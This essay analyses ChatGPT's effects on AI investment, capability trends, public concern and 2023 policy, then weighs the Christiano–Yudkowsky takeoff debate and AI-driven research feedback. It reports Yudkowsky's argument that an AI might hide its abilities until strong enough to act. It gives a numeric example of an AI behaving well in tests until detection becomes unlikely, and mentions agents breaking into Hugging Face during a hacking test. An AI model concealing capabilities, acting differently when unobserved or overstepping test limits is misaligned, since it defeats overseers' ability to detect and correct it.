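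Reasoning and money overlap as explanations, because reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that in early 2025 the laboratories said they could keep increasing that computing power at their current rate for only one or two more years. The expected slowdown has not appeared so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, 16 points higher than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier. OpenAI's research started the faster trend, and the new data centres may have kept it going.

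The choice of benchmarks could also exaggerate the acceleration. Three of Epoch AI's four measures mostly test mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

The forum post *General capability* argues, more fundamentally, that the size of a point on such an index depends on the assumptions behind it. If each point above 127 counted for about half as much, every model would keep its rank and most of the bend would disappear. METR's time horizon is less open to this objection because it measures tasks in minutes of human work. Epoch AI finds a smaller speed-up on that measure, of 40%, in October 2024, but METR's tasks are heavily weighted towards software. The acceleration was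 probably real for mathematics and code, but it is much less certain for tasks such as writing a tactful letter.

### What would have happened without ChatGPT

To measure ChatGPT's effect on spending, one would need to know what companies would have spent without it. The best evidence would be the budgets and chip orders they approved before 30 November 2022. Every AI company saw the launch, so they can't be compared with similar companies that didn't.

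Microsoft came closest of any company to knowing what was coming. It had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and put GPT-4 into Bing ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so it was almost certainly working with the model in 2022. Its 45% rise in capital spending in 2023 may therefore have been partly planned before the launch. But Microsoft also had to provide computers for ChatGPT's unexpected users, so its spending can't show what would have happened without the launch.

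Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that hyperscalers' capital spending has grown about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out, but its trend line starts with that release, so it can't separate GPT-4's effect from ChatGPT's. If OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, GPT-4 might have started the same boom 104 days later. At 70% annual growth, that delay would have made spending 14% lower at any given date, or about $58 billion lower in 2025. A one-year delay would have made it 41% lower.

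People who think the launch sped up a race can point to the abrupt rise in chip sales and to rivals' changes of plan. John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that growth had been particularly strong since the launch, when "AI fever took hold". Dario Amodei had held Claude back because he feared setting off such a race. The opposing view is that ChatGPT only revealed a race already under way. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, Google had spent more computing power on LaMDA than OpenAI had on GPT-3, and the largest training runs stayed on a trend that predated both companies' chatbots.

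Both views are partly right. Companies were already racing to build better models before November 2022, but the race to build data centres had hardly begun, and Meta and Google joined it too slowly to have been planning it all along. ChatGPT probably brought spending on data centres forward by between a few months and two years. Its effect on what models could do came later and was smaller, at least until 2025. Reasoning models would probably have arrived around the same time without it, since OpenAI was already training models by reinforcement learning.

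Any further speed-up will be harder to trace to ChatGPT, because AI systems now do part of the research. According to Globaia, METR estimated in a November 2026 assessment that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but warned that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

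## How the public and governments responded

It's hard to show that ChatGPT sped up progress in AI models, but opinion surveys show a clear change during its first months. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked American adults in six surveys how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results of all six.

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
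|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew's December 2022 survey began 12 days after ChatGPT's launch, so it isn't strictly a pre-launch measurement. But concern about AI was only one point higher than in 2021, when Pew worded the question slightly differently, so ChatGPT's first two weeks seem to have made hardly any difference. Concern then rose 14 points in under eight months. Pew surveyed 11,201 people in the summer of 2023, far too many for chance to explain a change that large.

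People had also heard more about AI by then. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports that 33% had heard a lot about it, up 7 points since December 2022. Greater awareness can't explain the rise in concern by itself, because in December 31% of the people who had heard a lot were mostly concerned, compared with 39% of those who had heard a little. If 7% of people had moved from "a little" to "a lot" and adopted the views of their new group, overall concern would have fallen by about half a point (0.07 × 8). Instead, concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and by 19 among those who had heard a little, so what people were hearing had probably changed.

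Pew didn't ask people why they had become more concerned. ChatGPT was the biggest AI story of those months, but there were also public warnings that AI could end humanity, and the survey can't separate the effects of the two. Only 14% of adults had tried ChatGPT by March 2023, so most of the newly concerned were presumably reacting to what they had read or heard.

The overall share of American adults who are mostly concerned about AI has barely moved since 2023, but concern has risen among the young and fallen among the middle-aged. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 are now mostly concerned, up from 42% in 2023. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share fell from 59% to 47%. Using chatbots doesn't seem to have reassured people much. About half of American adults used them in February 2026, according to Pew Research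 Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), up from a third in 2024, when the survey question was slightly different.

### The political sequence of 2023

The first political demand to get wide notice was a reaction to GPT-4. On 22 March 2023, eight days after that model's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They also complained of an "out-of-control race" between laboratories, which connects the letter indirectly to ChatGPT's success. GPT-4 had hardly affected ChatGPT's traffic, so the letter was probably a response to what the model could do, which most of the public had not seen.

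Italy's temporary ban was the government response most directly linked to ChatGPT. On 20 March, a bug exposed some users' personal data and chat queries. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) traces the investigation to the breach and to months of heavy media coverage. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data and did not tell people it was doing so. It also objected that the chatbot gave false information about people and that nothing prevented children under 13 from using it.

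Most of these objections applied equally to GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on web pages and had been selling since 2020. The Garante acted when it did because many people were using ChatGPT and newspapers were writing about it. It could act quickly because it was enforcing the GDPR, the EU's existing data protection law, and because its president can issue an urgent order alone and have the other members ratify it later.

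Managers from the authority and OpenAI met by video on 5 April. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, seven of them due by the end of the month. Among other things, OpenAI had to add an age check and let people correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible. ChatGPT was back in Italy about a month after the ban, according to an OpenAI statement in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

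Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at a US Senate hearing on 16 May. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing with a computer imitation of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Altman asked Congress to create an agency to license the most capable models.

Two weeks later Altman signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists as signatories Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and two of the field's most honoured scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The statement doesn't mention any product. Its timing suggests that ChatGPT had made people more willing to listen,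 but there's no direct evidence that any particular signatory would have refused to sign a year earlier.

The EU had been working on its AI Act since April 2021. The European Commission's first draft set duties according to a system's purpose, such as sorting job applicants, an approach that poorly suited models with many uses. Governments had noticed this problem before ChatGPT. The version that EU ministers adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch, already contained provisions on general-purpose AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament added specific duties for the makers of large models that others can adapt to many uses. The final deal in December 2023 kept rules for such models, with stricter ones for those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice that many. ChatGPT very likely made the negotiators more attentive and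 the rules stricter.

The two events of autumn 2023 were less directly linked to ChatGPT. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than any known model had used. Two days later, the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and other governments signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable AI. Neither the order nor the declaration mentions ChatGPT. The White House had already published principles for AI in October 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, but those were mostly about unfair automated decisions and privacy. The emphasis on very large general models came after the launch, and it seems unlikely that a British prime minister would have called such a summit in 2023 if ChatGPT had not been released.

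### A test of the fire-alarm argument

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that nothing would ever make it socially safe to say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, was close. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky explains that people don't want to look panicky, so they try to seem calm while checking how others react, and the others do the same.

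Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works more by making it socially acceptable to act than by informing people of a fire. He points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everybody hears the alarm and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

The organisers of the extinction statement wrote in its preamble that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that they hoped to overcome this, as quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). A similar problem would arise if 300 researchers privately feared that AI could cause a catastrophe, but each would say so only if at least 50 others did. They could all stay silent for years. If someone quietly collected their signatures and published them together, all 300 would speak out on the same day, though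 none had learned anything new about AI.

Yudkowsky thought that no achievement could serve as an alarm because people could always dispute its meaning. The first impressive things AI does tend to need less intelligence than people had supposed. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mostly that chess was easier than it looked. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* adds that AI has since passed other proposed thresholds, such as playing Go and creating art, but few people took any of them as a sign that AGI was imminent.

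Yudkowsky also thought expert opinion was a poor substitute for an alarm. In a survey of 352 AI researchers, those asked when machines could do every occupation forecast 121 years, while a random subset asked instead about every task forecast 44 years. He concluded that the respondents were giving answers that sounded respectable. Commenters on the essay offered a less damning explanation: the respondents with the longer forecast had just estimated dates for several particular occupations and wanted to be consistent.

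ChatGPT fairly directly tested one claim in Yudkowsky's essay. Some scientists had suggested that they would believe AGI was near once an AI seemed smart in conversation, and Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would already be an AGI. ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation to millions of people, including a later commenter on the essay who asked whether it was therefore an AGI. Hardly anyone in the field thought it was. This allowed for a period Yudkowsky had not expected, in which AI impressed the public but was still some way from the abilities he feared.

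During that period, talking about the danger became respectable. Company heads and famous scientists signed a warning about extinction, and a prime minister held a summit on related risks. Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong to expect that no event would make such concern acceptable. ChatGPT was only a modest advance on text-davinci-003 and no sign of imminent danger, but that doesn't much matter here, because by his own account a fire alarm can make it acceptable to react even when it is poor evidence of fire.

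He was more accurate about agreement and action. In 2023 there was still no consensus on how near AGI was, and InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement* noted that other experts were cautioning against alarmism. No laboratory made the six-month pause that the March letter had asked for. The warnings could also lose their new respectability. If years go by without a disaster, they may come to look silly, and people may be more reluctant to repeat them.

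ChatGPT raised alarm about AI, but it also showed companies how much they stood to gain by moving faster and pushed them into a race to release their own chatbots. Some of the people who signed the extinction statement ran companies in this race.

### What lasted until 2026

| Response | Days after ChatGPT's launch | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 22 March 2023 | 112 | No six-month pause followed |
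| Italy's ban, 30 March 2023 | 120 | Lifted after a month; a court annulled the later fine |
| Senate hearing, 16 May 2023 | 167 | Congress has not created a licensing agency |
| US executive order, 30 October 2023 | 334 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley summit, 1 November 2023 | 336 | Further summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi |
| EU duties for general-purpose models, 2 August 2025 | 976 | In force |

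Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT led OpenAI to change the product, although the fine that followed was annulled. Within weeks of the ban, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training and introduced age checks. A commentator in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) doubts that it would have done any of this voluntarily. In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, decided to fine OpenAI €15 million, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined the alleged violations. The same commentator notes that authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations in 2023, and that by March 2026 none had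 published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

The most lasting result of the Bletchley summit is probably Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government announced at the time and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It still tests new models. The American order lasted less than 15 months because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature. The EU's rules took by far the longest to arrive, and repealing them would require another law.

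Public concern about AI has stayed at about the level it reached in the summer of 2023. Pew's latest survey came a few weeks too early to show any effect of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response to that year's trouble with agents, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, backed an AI Kill Switch Act. A bipartisan bill with that name would have been hard to imagine in 2022, though many bills never become law.

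How quickly governments responded depended mostly on whether they already had the legal power to act. Italy's Garante banned ChatGPT ten days after the data breach. The EU's new duties didn't apply until 32 months after ChatGPT's launch, even though the EU had begun drafting the law before then. On METR's trend, the time horizon of leading models grew about 1.5-fold between ChatGPT's launch and Italy's ban, threefold by the Bletchley summit, and 26-fold by the time the EU's duties applied.

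Governments might respond faster to the next important advance than they did in 2023, because they now have staff who test models and laws they can amend. But ChatGPT was unusually easy to notice, since any official could open a web page and try it. If the next advance stays inside a laboratory for months, as GPT-4 did, officials may not know about it.

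## Which kind of jump matters for arguments about AI takeoff

The way takeoff goes will partly determine how much warning governments get before the next important advance. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had both stated views on takeoff before ChatGPT existed. Its success may test those views, but a jump in users tests different claims from a jump in ability.

### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

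In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano defined a slow takeoff by world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He predicted that output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. It now doubles about every 25 years, according to the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is growth of about 2.8% a year, compared with 19% for doubling in four years and 100% for doubling in one. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be extremely fast by ordinary standards, but everyone would be able to see for several years that something enormous was happening.

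His basic argument was that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so it usually comes first. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would also be very useful, so it would have changed the economy before the very powerful one arrived. He thought the history of technology mostly fitted this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Christiano considered human evolution the best argument against his view, since chimpanzees and humans have similar brains but only humans build spaceships. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, so a small change could greatly improve that ability. The blog post compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has neglected to hire a sales department, so its sales soar as soon as it hires one. AI companies, however, are trying to make their systems useful,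 so they should find most of the easy gains early. Even so, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the essay in 2021, accepting that some quantity will always turn out to have risen smoothly, but he thought people would know which one only afterwards. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes everything in society, though the rate of progress is the same.

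He also denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect, or even 10%. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. A nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction existed only an hour before the first one that could.

Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow at an ordinary rate until AI suddenly killed everyone, and he had two further reasons for this. First, regulators can keep a useful AI off the market for years, as with self-driving cars, but an AI wouldn't need their approval to cause a catastrophe. Second, an AI planning to act against people might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to succeed.

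This makes Yudkowsky's view hard to test in advance. He and Christiano both expect steady growth at first, so their predictions look the same for years. They disagree about what follows: Christiano expects the growth to eventually become very fast, while Yudkowsky expects it to end without warning. After their debate, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Christiano's prediction about output a 69% chance, about four points lower than before.

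### Matching each jump to an argument

| Kind of jump | What it bears on | The evidence from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether safety methods tested on weaker systems still work, and whether one project can get far ahead | Close relatives of the model were already on sale |
| Adoption | Whether AI raises world output well before it is extremely powerful | Very fast growth in users, with little effect on output |
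| Attention | How much warning people get | Attention came suddenly, months after most of the ability |
| Investment | How fast later progress is | Spending on chips rose within months |

If each model is only slightly better than the last, developers can try a safety method on one and learn something about the next. OpenAI relied on this in November 2022, when it judged ChatGPT mainly by whether it was safer than similar models already in public use. A large jump in capability would make such comparisons much less useful. ChatGPT is mild evidence that these comparisons can work, at least for a chatbot whose worst outputs resembled those of its predecessors.

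Smooth progress in ability doesn't guarantee smooth changes in behaviour, however. Suppose an AI has a goal its makers would object to, and getting caught would cost it 50 times as much as success would gain. If p is its chance of going undetected, acting pays only when

p > 50 × (1 − p),

which means p must exceed about 98%. At 97% the AI behaves well in every test, and at 99% it acts. Yudkowsky made this argument without the numbers, and ChatGPT's launch has no bearing on it either way.

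Capability jumps also affect who is in control. In a fast takeoff, the first successful team might have no serious rival, while in a slow one, many companies and governments would shape the outcome. ChatGPT's 100 million users gave OpenAI a much bigger lead in users than in technology. OpenAI was not years ahead technically, since Google and Anthropic had comparable chatbots in 2022.

Adoption matters for Christiano's test because a useful AI raises output only if people use it. ChatGPT showed that software can reach millions of people before regulators have met to discuss it, which weakens Yudkowsky's argument about delays, at least for chatbots. But so far the effect on output has been small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity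 or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three years. Christiano's four-year doubling would require more than 20 times that increase in a single year.

Attention determines how much of the available time people use to prepare. If AI becomes dangerous in year 10 and governments need four years to build an effective response, they must start by year 6, however smooth the progress was. ChatGPT probably led them to start earlier than they otherwise would have. Yudkowsky doubts that this helps much. He pointed to Covid, when governments were plainly alarmed but did not rush to build more vaccine factories. In his view, people who expect a gradual takeoff to bring sensible policies are imagining governments that think as they do.

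A jump in investment can make progress both faster and smoother. Yudkowsky's examples of sudden progress included AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which was far stronger than earlier ones. Christiano replied that too few people had been working on Go to fill in the intermediate steps. If investors put trillions into AI, he expects far fewer surprises of that kind. But a sudden rise in spending can itself cause a jump in progress. If spending in a neglected field normally doubles each year and then rises 16-fold in one year, the field gets four years of spending growth in that year. The largest AI training runs stayed close to their earlier trend after ChatGPT, with no such jump.

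### The argument over revenue

In 2023, Christiano argued that AI's commercial success was already evidence against a fast takeoff. He estimated that large general-purpose AI systems would earn about $1 billion that year. He expected such systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. The rival view allowed the takeoff to begin at almost any earlier point, from ten people in a basement to an industry earning almost that much.

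He represented the rival view by spreading its predictions evenly over the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. If revenue reaches r dollars a year with no takeoff, the share of that range already ruled out is

(log₁₀ r − 7) / 6.

At $1 billion this is one-third. At $100 billion it would be two-thirds. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky in particular had not acknowledged this evidence.

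Steven Byrnes, a researcher who thinks a fast takeoff is likely, rejected the calculation. He didn't regard language models as early versions of the AI he was worried about, so his theory of takeoff made no prediction about their revenue. The law of conservation of energy doesn't predict how quickly tritium decays either, and that isn't evidence against it. He also thought everyone should have expected AI to earn a billion dollars, because translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry and tourists had been using poor machine translation since the 1990s.

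Christiano answered that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff also predicts that weaker AI won't transform the economy first. That prediction gets less plausible as weaker AI earns more. He compared this to a disagreement between Alice, who thinks the world will end at a fixed time, and Bob, who thinks it could end at any moment before then. Every uneventful day is evidence against Bob, though no single day proves him wrong.

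A commenter in the same discussion defended Yudkowsky by distinguishing weak thinking, which can be profitable, from a stronger kind that can keep expanding into new fields. Yudkowsky could become less sure how much money weak thinking would make and still believe in the distinction. Christiano wanted a list of tasks that weak thinking would never be able to do.

Byrnes expects a fast takeoff, with less than two years between the point when it is widely known how AGI algorithms can work and the point when progress becomes explosive. Because he starts counting only once the knowledge is widespread, a method could already have matured for years among a few specialists. This complicates any hope for another warning like ChatGPT, since the public would see only the last and fastest part of the progress, much as most people missed the models between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

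If Byrnes is right that the decisive method won't be a language model, then we can learn little about takeoff from ChatGPT's gradual history. He also expected language models to level off as assistants to skilled people, though he admitted he could be completely wrong. That forecast looks weaker now because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, AI agents have recently improved on the best known results for some optimisation problems.

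### How much ChatGPT should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move a belief. If G is gradualism, F is the rival view and E is the event, then

P(G | E) / P(F | E) = [P(G) / P(F)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | F)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the event under one view divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a hugely popular product built on technology already on sale, like ChatGPT, had a 50% chance of appearing under gradualism and a 40% chance under the rival view. The ratio is 1.25, so someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should now give gradualism a probability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.20), or about 56%.

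The more the predictions differ, the larger the change. The table applies the rule to someone who starts at 50% in each case. The revenue rows use Christiano's version of the rival view, which Byrnes disputes.

| Evidence | Chance if gradualism is right | Chance if its rival is right | New belief in gradualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launch like ChatGPT's (invented figures) | 50% | 40% | 56% |
| AI revenue reaches $1 billion a year | 100% | 67% | 60% |
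| AI revenue reaches $100 billion a year | 100% | 33% | 75% |
| AI wins mathematics gold by the end of 2025 | 4% | 16% | 20% |

The last row comes from the one question on which Christiano and Yudkowsky found a useful disagreement. In 2021, Christiano gave a 4% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that their models had reached that standard.

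This was a real success for Yudkowsky, though lowering belief in gradualism to 20% probably overstates what it implies about takeoff. Christiano soon noticed that he had underestimated how often four correct solutions out of six were enough for gold. If he had said 8%, the new belief in gradualism would be 33%. Both men were also guessing how much effort laboratories would put into mathematics, which has little to do with whether takeoff is gradual. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recommends updating only a little towards Yudkowsky if an AI won gold.

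Weak evidence can add up. Five independent events, each as informative as ChatGPT's release in the invented example, would raise a belief from 50% to 75%. But the well-known launches aren't independent, since several relied on the same research, and people remember them because they were sudden. Anyone who thinks ChatGPT's release was equally likely under both views should not change their belief because of it.

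### Why continuous progress can still be fast

Smooth growth can still leave people little time. Suppose AI can do any work that people do, and its output triples every year while human output stays at 100.

| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
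| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

World output almost doubles in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. An economist could still have called year 2 normal. If AI output quadrupled annually instead, world output would rise by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling. That would be a fast takeoff, even though no trend had broken.

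Tom Davidson tried to estimate how long the transition would take in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asked how much time would pass between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could do all of them. His model measures progress in effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. The time needed is roughly

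years = gap / growth,

with both quantities counted in factors of ten. Davidson thought the gap was between one and nine factors of ten, most likely around four.

Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have added about another threefold a year. Combined, that is 13.5-fold growth a year, or 1.13 orders of magnitude. At that rate, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes three and a half years to close, a gap of one takes 11 months, and a gap of nine takes eight years.

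The rate would probably not stay constant. In Davidson's model, better AI brings in more investment and speeds up work on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster as the gap closes. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he gave a 50% chance that the transition takes less than three years and a 10% chance that it takes less than three months. These times are short partly because AI would probably automate AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time it could do 20% of all cognitive work, it might already be doing much more than 20% of the research.

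*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the same framework, distinguishes how fast AI improves from how fast its effect on the world grows. When ChatGPT launched, AI's effect changed much faster than its ability. In a takeoff driven by automated research, ability could instead rise quickly inside a few laboratories while the economy hardly changed.

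Speed also affects how far ahead one project can get, even when progress is smooth. At METR's long-run pace, with the time horizon doubling every 207 days, a laboratory six months ahead has models with 1.8 times its rival's horizon. If the horizon doubled every 30 days, the same six-month lead would give it models with 68 times its rival's horizon.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about AI that improves AI. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at this will come before AI that is excellent at it. Yudkowsky replied that a small change in a feedback loop can greatly change the outcome. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron leads to k new ones on average. The reaction dies out if k is 0.999 but grows without limit if k is 1.001.

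Cunningham and colleagues looked for the corresponding threshold in AI research. They call growth self-sustaining if AI's abilities would keep improving faster and faster even if no researchers or chips were added. Many fields have feedback but don't meet this condition. In agriculture and semiconductors, new ideas have become harder to find, so steady progress has required more and more researchers.

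Their calculation has three parts. The first is the return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1. The second is how much better algorithms improve AI. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms adds about 6.5 points. The third is u, the proportional gain in research productivity from each additional point. The strength of the loop is

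s = 1 × u × 6.5,

and growth sustains itself if s is above 1. Each point must therefore make research about 15% more productive (1/6.5). From reports of how much AI helps engineers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. That gives s a value of about 0.6.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up algorithmic progress. Let g be the rate at which algorithms would improve if better algorithms did nothing to help research. In this simple model, the long-run rate with the loop is g / (1 − s).

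| Gain in research productivity per point | Loop strength, s | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33 | 1.5 × g |
| 9% | 0.59 | 2.4 × g |
| 12% | 0.78 | 4.5 × g |
| 15% | 0.98 | 40 × g |
| 16% | 1.04 | No steady rate: growth keeps accelerating |

Both men can find support in these numbers. AI that is mediocre at improving AI evidently exists, as Christiano expected, and it noticeably speeds up progress before the loop can sustain itself. But only the small difference between 12% and 16% separates fast growth from growth that keeps accelerating. How long the intermediate period lasts depends on how quickly u rises, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising lately.

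The 9% is very uncertain. Another method in the same paper multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI by a measure of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Available estimates of that measure range from 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 it would have to spend roughly all of it. The real share is unknown but probably still low, so this method suggests a weaker loop. It may soon suggest a stronger one, because OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

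An acceleration could also stall. Suppose training a model needs two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI makes the second one a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and no further improvement to the second process can bring it below $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also think AI might become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without becoming much better at the broader work that makes up most of the economy. Christiano's test is based on world output, so it would barely register that improvement.

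Outsiders can't observe this loop directly. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much laboratories spend running AI for their own research, one of the main figures needed to tell whether the threshold is near.
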